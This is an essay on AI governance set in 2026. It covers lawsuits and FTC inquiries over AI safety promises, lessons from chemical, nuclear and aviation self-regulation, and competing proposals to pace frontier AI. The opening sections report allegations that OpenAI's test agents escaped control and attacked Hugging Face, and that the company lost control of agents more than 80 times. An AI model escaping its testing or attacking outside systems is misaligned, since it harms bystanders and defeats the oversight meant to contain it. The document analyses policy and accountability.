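On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it strictly controlled its experimental tests, but removed safeguards from models during testing and missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face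 told it.

Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports a more specific charge that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. If the court agrees, a voluntary framework will have helped make the company liable under a law that does not mention AI.

OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it took misalignment seriously and would keep working constructively with the attorney general. The comparison with other labs could help OpenAI if the question is whether it was unusually careless. It is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, because OpenAI's assurances could still be false even if its rivals had similar accidents.

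The investigation has already produced information that voluntary disclosure hadn't. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior. The two counts may use different definitions, and some of the 80 may be minor. The state sought details that would clarify this, but it alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

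California wants an injunction, the return of ill-gotten gains, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. The method of counting violations could matter more than the amount per violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, which OpenAI, with $10 billion in annual revenue, takes in every 21 minutes. If it instead counted one violation by each entity for each of 100,000 misled customers, the penalties would total $500 million.

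An injunction could matter more than either sum, because OpenAI would need a judge's permission to stop complying with it, whereas it could end a pause of its own at any time. Headwaters Wire reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September 2026 and ended it on 1 October.

The nuisance claim also fills a gap in consumer law, which mainly protects people who buy things. Hugging Face was a bystander, not a misled customer, and the victims of a dangerous model will often be bystanders too. Public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that harms the community, whether or not the company promised anything. But courts developed that law for problems like polluted rivers and blocked roads, and OpenAI can argue that it fits software tests badly.

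Florida had brought a similar case in June over ChatGPT. Its attorney general accuses OpenAI of deceptive trade practices and wants to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation. Much of the complaint concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, including children, so the case will test a different kind of safety promise.

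In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, under the same Californian competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It cites a statement by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there is about a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", and concludes that the defendants "must be stopped".

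The nonprofits will have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which is harder for a campaign group than for the state. The nonprofits' use of the warnings as evidence could also lead companies' lawyers to advise leaders to stop giving candid estimates of danger.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can investigate safety promises nationwide. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena is a demand for evidence,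 and the FTC has not shown that either company broke the law.

To prove deception, the FTC would have to identify a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affected their decisions. "We test every model for biological risks before release" could qualify if it was false, but "We take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be proved false. Consumer law shares SB 53's main weakness, because a company that openly weakens its framework isn't deceiving anyone about the change.

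A first FTC case of this kind usually ends in an order to stop, without a civil fine. If the company breaks the order, it can owe more than $50,000 per violation. The order can also last for many years and require outside assessments. For a company that depends on frequent releases, such an order could be a bigger burden than one of California's fines.

Consumer law punishes deceptive claims, which gives companies a perverse incentive to say nothing about safety. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, so the state has claims to check.

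### The export order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to suspend an AI model that was already released. Export controls let the government decide which foreign countries, companies and people may receive sensitive technology. Congress did not design them to make AI safe, but the order shows that the federal government can stop a frontier model without a dedicated AI safety law.

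Unlike California in a deception case, the department didn't have to prove that the developer had broken a promise. An export order also works quickly. A lawsuit over a released model could take years, customers would go on using the model in the meantime, and a fine would come after the harm.

Export controls have serious drawbacks as a way to regulate safety. They govern who receives a technology, so they are a poor fit for a model that endangers Americans or for experiments that never leave a company's own computers. They don't give developers a safety standard to meet in advance or require them to report incidents. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from much of the court review that other agencies face, so a company has fewer ways to challenge a mistaken or politically motivated order.

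## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

Chemical companies, nuclear operators and aircraft makers all tried some form of self-regulation long before AI companies did, but the outside enforcement they faced differed greatly. The chemical industry's programme began with no outside inspectors and no real penalties. Nuclear operators inspected one another, and both an insurer and a federal regulator could act on bad results. Boeing worked under a strict law, but the agency that enforced it let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking.

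### Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 its main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. As King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction" of waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently fell short,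 but it had never done so.

King and Lenox tested the programme with data that factories must send to the US Environmental Protection Agency about their toxic emissions. They covered 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They measured pollution like this:

1. *Weight each chemical by its danger.* The law requires emergency action after a spill of one pound of arsenic or 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.
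2. *Compare similar plants.* They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant with a score of 120 where 100 was normal was 20 points too dirty.
3. *Track the gap.* If the plant fell to 110 the next year but similar plants fell to 90, it was still 20 points too dirty and had made no relative progress.

Members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. The industry's total emissions, weighted by danger, fell by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before the programme, so the extra progress came from companies outside it. Companies with dirtier plants had been more likely to join, and King and Lenox suspected that some of them wanted the protection of a respectable label.

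The evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explain that this method relies on the few plants that joined or left during the period. They also distrust the output figures behind the estimates, because a plant whose production fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. Their working paper used other methods to account for differences between companies that join and those that don't, and still found no reduction in pollution relative to a plant's size.

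Responsible Care did better at reducing accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69%. A different statistical method put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still mean savings of $180 million a year.

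Under the same codes, the same companies therefore seem to have reduced accidents but not pollution. One likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and gets on the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies find it easier to keep a promise when breaking it hurts them, as in the milder version of the two-company game.

The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that after a major crisis, an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others, and that this harm shrank once Responsible Care existed. Members benefited from this, but a trade association can provide the same benefit by changing public opinion of the industry without changing its emissions.

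### What outside certification added

The association announced a tougher version in 2002. Its spokesman told Duke University's student newspaper that the new system included a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, independent auditors had to certify every member's management system.

Third-party certification had little measurable effect, although it looks like the obvious remedy for a programme that let companies assess their own performance. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of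 accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. The auditors may have had less to improve if Responsible Care had already prevented many accidents before 2005.

The auditors checked that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but a company could pass with modest goals. That probably explains much of the disappointment over pollution. Illinois's planned audits of AI companies have a similar weakness.

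The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members had cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45% since 2017, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2%. The number of facilities reporting those pollutants rose by 14%, so the average reporting facility emitted less of them. Without the same figures for non-members, nobody can tell how much Responsible Care contributed to these changes.

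### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Over the following years, companies, including some that had run their own plants well, cancelled nearly 100 planned or half-built reactors. The founding chairman of the industry's new safety body said each operator had become "a hostage of each other licensee". The political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his book *Hostages of Each Other* from the remark.

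The operators set up that body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), before the end of the year. By 2010 it had a staff of about 400 and an annual budget of $99 million. Its president at the time, James Ellis, described its methods to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in remarks reprinted by the consultancy StoneTurn (2011). They work roughly as follows:

1. *Inspection by peers.* A team visits each plant about every two years. It includes staff on loan from other operators, who know what a well-run control room looks like.
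2. *A rating.* INPO gives each plant a numerical score. It introduced the scores after its first five years, when some members had ignored its findings.
3. *Comparison.* INPO discusses the ratings at an annual meeting of all the chief executives. StoneTurn, summarising Rees, calls this "management by embarrassment".
4. *Escalation.* If a plant's managers won't act, INPO goes over their heads to the chief executive or the company's board.
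5. *Insurance.* The industry's collective insurer covers only INPO members and uses the ratings to help set premiums.
6. *The regulator.* The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can inspect a plant itself and order it to shut.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how the pressure works. INPO's president wrote to the chairman of the plant's owner, calling standards there "unacceptably low". According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, INPO had counted 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance. Rees describes how INPO went about getting the plant's managers replaced. But the NRC had already ordered Peach Bottom to shut in 1987, after it learned that operators were sleeping on duty, so the reactors were earning nothing when the chairman received INPO's letter.

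King and Lenox also emphasise the regulator's role, noting that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO didn't need to involve the NRC often for members to know that it could.

### How much credit INPO deserves

The industry's record improved. In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced by running constantly, and it shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2010, Ellis said, it produced more than 91% and typically had no automatic shutdowns in a year, and workers' radiation exposure was about a sixth of what it had been.

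These are INPO's figures, but plants' output and shutdowns are hard to fake. It is much less clear how much INPO influenced them. Every American operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention this as a reason to study the chemical industry instead. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators had a strong financial reason to keep their reactors running. INPO's Jeff Place gives the operators' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

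Some critics thought the NRC relied too heavily on INPO. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel. StoneTurn notes that the NRC had placed the plant in its top category shortly before. Two layers of inspection had not prevented the damage, though later reviews concluded that the NRC and the operator could have done so by following their own procedures.

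INPO also gives the public very little information. It originally sent its reports to the whole industry but later restricted them to the operator concerned, so that staff would speak more freely. The NRC can also see them, but INPO fought the campaigner Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep them from the public. Rees could write his book only because one operator, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal agency that must release documents. In 1985 a review by industry leaders recommended naming the best and worst plants. According to StoneTurn, the industry rejected only that recommendation.

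### The Boeing 737 MAX

Nobody may sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to approve technical work on its behalf. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling called this "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts", with Boeing as its main case.

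The praise was reasonable at the time. The National Commission reported that major accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, although airlines were flying at least ten times as much. The risk per flight had therefore dropped by more than 95%.

Two new Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had designed the software to act on a single sensor and had left it out of the pilots' manual.

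The official investigations traced part of the failure to certification. During development, Boeing had increased the amount MCAS could move the plane's horizontal tail from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The FAA officials who agreed to leave the software out of the manual didn't know about that change. A panel of aviation authorities from ten jurisdictions found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA's oversight had been grossly insufficient.

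Boeing's authorised employees were also in a difficult position. In a 2016 internal survey published by the committee, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing was trying to catch up with a rival Airbus model, and it had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. An engineer who raised doubts about MCAS therefore risked delaying the plane and losing Boeing a sale.

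After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows why regulators need independent expertise as well as legal power. The FAA had far more legal power over Boeing than any American agency has over an AI company's release, but it couldn't use that power against a danger it didn't understand. The law did eventually let the FAA ground the MAX for 20 months and make Boeing change the software, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation. A trade association could not have imposed these measures on a member that refused.

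### When self-regulation has worked

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King draws on his research to identify three conditions for success. Successful programmes use a threat from campaigners or government to discipline members, have an impartial evaluator of compliance, and give members a forum for changing the rules. The nuclear operators met all three conditions, while the chemical companies held plenty of meetings but, in the early years, had no impartial evaluation and little discipline.

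The later chemical studies suggest that the success of self-regulation also depends on whether the evaluator checks what people care about. INPO's inspectors look at how a plant runs, while Responsible Care's auditors looked at management systems, and their audits didn't reduce emissions.

The National Commission described two failures that show what can happen when the outside threat goes away. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. It scrapped the programme in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the housing market, and its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities had a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash, and the Environmental Protection Agency held off regulating the ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons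 of the waste. The National Commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government oversight but can't replace it.

Wider research on voluntary environmental programmes has found mixed results. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, describe conflicting studies of the 33/50 programme, in which the US government asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. An early study credited the programme with significant reductions, but a later one argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied ISO 14001, an international management standard with outside audits, and found that certified plants in their study cut pollution more than others. Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020) reviewed this literature and favoured combining voluntary and mandatory pressure over relying on voluntary programmes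 alone.

### How AI compares

AI companies have some of the nuclear operators' advantages but few of the arrangements that made INPO's ratings matter.

| Condition | Nuclear operators, 2010 | Chemical companies, 1990s | Frontier AI companies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 | About 180 in the association | A handful of leaders, with rivals close behind |
| One company's accident hurts the rest | Strongly | Strongly after Bhopal | Partly |
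| Inspection of actual conduct | About every two years | None under the programme | Only where a company allows it |
| Cost of a bad result | Higher premiums, embarrassment, lost jobs | Mild peer pressure | Mostly bad publicity |
| Regulator that can stop operations | Yes | Not for breaking the codes | In the EU, but rarely in the United States |

The best reason for optimism about the AI pledges is that few companies are involved. Five or six chief executives can meet in one room, and each would notice if another stayed away. Free riding is also harder to hide in such a small group than it was among 180 chemical companies.

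Shared reputation also helps self-regulation among AI companies, but less than it did among nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California sued only OpenAI. The federal consumer inquiry and the nonprofits' lawsuit included other companies, which gives each company some reason to care how the others behave. But AI companies also advertise their models as safer than their rivals', so a company may hope to gain customers after a rival's accident, whereas an electric utility in Ohio couldn't take Pennsylvania's customers.

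That difference also affects inspection. Most nuclear operators in INPO's early decades were regulated utilities that didn't compete with one another, so an engineer on loan could inspect another company's plant without learning much that would hurt it. An OpenAI engineer who spent five weeks inside Anthropic might leave with its most valuable research. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raised the same worry about copying INPO in offshore drilling, and warned that cooperation among competitors could break antitrust law. AI companies would need inspectors from outside the industry, such as METR's, whose experience at Anthropic shows how much a company may still want to redact.

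Reactors also change slowly. A plant that INPO visited in 2008 was much the same in 2010, and inspectors could judge it against decades of operating experience. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, shelved its successor and released another within about three months in 2026. An inspection every two years would miss several generations of models, and inspectors would have no settled standard to apply. The uneven compliance scores of AI companies partly reflect this, since no measure of an AI company's safety is as plain as the number of times a reactor shut itself down.

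The other big difference is foreign competition. An AI company that spends longer on testing can lose customers to a developer in China that never joined the scheme, whereas no American utility lost business because a foreign reactor operator cut corners. The nuclear industry created an international counterpart to INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, only after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

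## The dispute over stronger binding rules

The nuclear industry set up its watchdogs after reactors had melted down, but some of the people who build frontier AI have asked for oversight without waiting for a comparable disaster. On 28 July 2026, in the same month that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a statement, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

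The first-day list that akrolsmir copied has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,386, according to the statement's website, but this is still a small minority of the companies' staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided early signatures by each company's employee count on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its DeepMind lab. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

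Seventy of the first signatories added comments, and they disagreed about who should act. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wrote that the risks were too consequential to leave to "voluntary industry commitments alone" and called for binding oversight now. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had objected in 2024 to staff disclosing secrets, thought that pacing might be justified but hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a careless attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one improvised in a crisis.

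They could all sign because the statement was only about preparing to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thought it far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, someone would close it immediately. Because the wording was loose, OpenAI and Anthropic could also endorse the statement without accepting any particular rule, and both did.

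### Amodei's plan for legislation

Dario Amodei's plan for a federal law is much more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued in September that companies should let in outside evaluators, that democratic countries should coordinate the pace of AI, and that the United States should seek an agreement with China. On 30 November Amodei turned this into five principles for legislation, as Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported:

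1. *Risk assessment.* A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. *Outside testing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each frontier model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use.
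3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to give outsiders roughly the access that its own employees have.
4. *A speed limit.* A company would have to wait before it used a much more capable model to help build the next one.
5. *Pacing.* The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Giving the government the power to block training would be the biggest change. California's SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a release, let alone a training run. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" for these decisions, so that officials can't make them secretly or arbitrarily. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, agrees that the government should have the power but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so new.

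The wait would last 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it. If a company finished a model on 1 March, it could not use the model to improve its successors until 30 April at the earliest. This rule alone would not stop the company from selling the model in the meantime. Lifland's group estimated that such a wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The group considers both estimates very uncertain. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than either estimated delay.

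The two also disagree about pausing AI development. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology's benefits are so large. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China, returning to slow development only if the negotiations failed.

Amodei also writes that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes and supports both positions. They matter for judging Amodei's motives, because an industry that writes its own rules usually asks for the opposite.

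### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

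Limits like these need a common measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next piece of a text. Suppose a model predicts three words of a book, one at a time, and gives the correct words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and its cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Because lower is better, a limit on capability would be a score that no company could go below without permission.

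Perplexity is easy to measure and gives a single number, which would avoid much of the argument over what counts as "meaningful" help with a weapon. But it measures how well a model predicts text, and the models that caused trouble in 2026 did so by taking actions. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan published the company's own scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A perplexity limit would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could keep rewarding its model for completing long tasks, which might make the model a far better hacker without improving its text prediction.

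OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which seems a sensible place to start. But the proposal doesn't specify where the limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. For now it is another voluntary pledge, and no company has signed it yet.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Both proposals would restrain every leading company at once, and critics find this convenient. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Mowshowitz objects that by trying to set an example while leading the race, Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its speed as well as its safety practices. He considers even its best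 practices "woefully inadequate".

The companies reply that if only one of them holds back, this mostly gives the others an advantage. Amodei writes that even if nearly every company is safe, a single unsafe one can endanger the public. OpenAI made a similar argument, saying that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost" and that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules.

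This is a good reply about speed, as the two-company game shows, but a poor one about most of the other items on Amodei's list. A company can assess its risks, disclose its incidents and let in evaluators even if its rivals don't, and Anthropic has already done much of this. A company that says it will accept evaluators only when everyone else does is probably worried about something other than falling behind its rivals.

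The companies also can't simply agree to slow down, because competition law generally forbids rivals to coordinate on holding back their products, even when they believe they are doing it for the public. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned antitrust rules among the obstacles in her comment on Pacing the Frontier. So even people who prefer voluntary pacing may need the government to act first, if only to permit the agreement.

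### What the companies told lawmakers

A bill would bind a company's rivals too, so supporting one doesn't put the company at a disadvantage the way slowing down alone could. A company's record on bills is therefore better evidence than its essays of whether it sincerely wants shared rules.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave it cautious support |
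| California's SB 53 (2025) | Opposed it, then asked in 2026 to extend it | Endorsed it before it passed |
| Federal relief from state AI laws (2025) | Asked the White House for it | Amodei publicly opposed a version with no federal rules |

OpenAI's early record on binding rules is poor. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. A month later *Time* published documents, obtained through freedom of information requests, showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 to keep general-purpose systems like its own out of the AI Act's "high-risk" category. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to SB 1047's author that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. But in March 2025, when the White House asked for ideas for its AI plan, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal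 government that would give companies relief from state laws. It is reasonable to prefer federal rules to fifty sets of state rules, but a proposal to replace state rules with federal pledges is harder to reconcile with Altman's Senate testimony.

Anthropic has been more consistent, though its position also changed. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove most of SB 1047's power to punish companies before any harm had occurred. The legislators adopted some of its suggestions, and Amodei then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Two years later he asked Congress to create a power to block models before they have harmed anyone. He explains the change by saying that slowing down made little sense when models were too weak to act in the world, and that in 2026 AI began to speed up its own development. That may well be true, but it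 also means that the company lobbied against strong pre-harm enforcement while there was still plenty of time to set it up.

Campaign spending follows a similar pattern. Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for limits, was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman donated as an individual, and the committee says it wants a single national framework rather than no rules. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side of the dispute.

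Lobbying reports reveal less than letters, because companies must tell Congress how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, but the reports don't show whether the extra money went toward stronger rules or weaker ones. A law requiring companies to disclose their position on each bill would cost little and make it much harder for them to call for regulation publicly while opposing it privately.

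### Who would gain from the rules

Amodei's plan "met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often by making them too expensive for newcomers to follow. The worry extends beyond opponents of regulation. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed Pacing the Frontier while declaring himself "firmly opposed to regulatory capture".

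Mandatory testing could burden small companies more than large ones. If outside tests cost $20 million for each model, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on testing one model, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 removes most of this problem, but it would also exempt a start-up whose model is dangerous.

The effect of the speed limit is harder to predict. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another and both must wait 90 days before using a new model for research. The leader keeps its three-month lead, so the rule has protected its position. But if the wait applies only to models that are much more capable than anything already in use, the follower might not have to wait, because the leader's model would be in use by then. In that case the leader would lose most of its advantage. Legislators who worry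 about capture therefore have reason to examine how the rule defines the models that must wait.

Other parts of the plan don't fit Sacks's charge very well. A company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to ask for state laws on top of the federal one, continued exposure to lawsuits, or outsiders with access to its offices. Sacks could still be right that Anthropic expects to benefit. Most companies support only rules they can accept, and a rule can serve both the public and its sponsor. The best protection is probably to have people with no stake in Anthropic write the details.

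### Whether officials could keep up

Regulators may not understand frontier AI well enough to regulate it, partly because AI companies pay far better than governments do. Even the officials who oversaw Boeing, with decades of experience with aircraft, misunderstood the software that brought down two planes. An official who can't evaluate a safety argument may approve everything or block a harmless model out of caution.

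Amodei's answer is to let agencies license outside organisations to do the testing. That would help with salaries, but few such organisations exist, and they depend on the companies for access. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the country needs "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". A regulator could build some of that expertise on the job, since its staff would see every company's private test results, which no outsider sees now. A lack of expertise is a good reason to hire people before giving them the power to block a training run, but a weak reason never to start regulating.

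Rules also become outdated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Dawn Song of Meta, who supports preparing to pace AI, warned against "arbitrary thresholds" that miss the real risk and hold back innovation.

The usual solution is for the law to set the duty and an agency to update the details, as Amodei proposes for the length of the wait. But the more an agency can change without a vote, the more a company can gain by befriending it, and the harder it is to predict what will be legal next year. Still, the companies' own frameworks change even faster, and companies can change them without outside approval.

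Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a harder case because their developers cannot monitor users, recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, or stop people from removing its safeguards. A rule that required any of these things would in effect ban open models above a certain capability, and researchers, small companies and poorer countries would lose tools they can inspect and adapt themselves. That loss isn't worth it for models too weak to cause a catastrophe. But when a model can do serious damage, there is more reason to test it carefully before release, because nobody can recall it afterward. A rule based on capability can exempt most open models and still cover the few that are dangerous.

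Brandon Houghton of OpenAI raised the opposite problem, that if rules cover only publicly available models, companies may keep their best systems private, where only a few people can use them and nobody independent can examine them. This is a reason to include training and internal use, as Amodei does.

### China and the power of the state

The most common objection in Washington is foreign competition, and several signers of Pacing the Frontier share that concern. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wrote that the United States should not slow down while its competitors keep going. Alex Zhao, also of OpenAI, thought that American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat.

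Amodei would combine domestic rules with measures to slow China down. These include blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, closing off remote access to data centres, protecting model weights, and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. If these measures work, American companies can use part of their lead to work on safety. But nobody knows how large the lead is or how long the controls will hold. Lifland thinks the lead is far shorter than the many years that safety requires, so a domestic slowdown would have to lead to an agreement with China.

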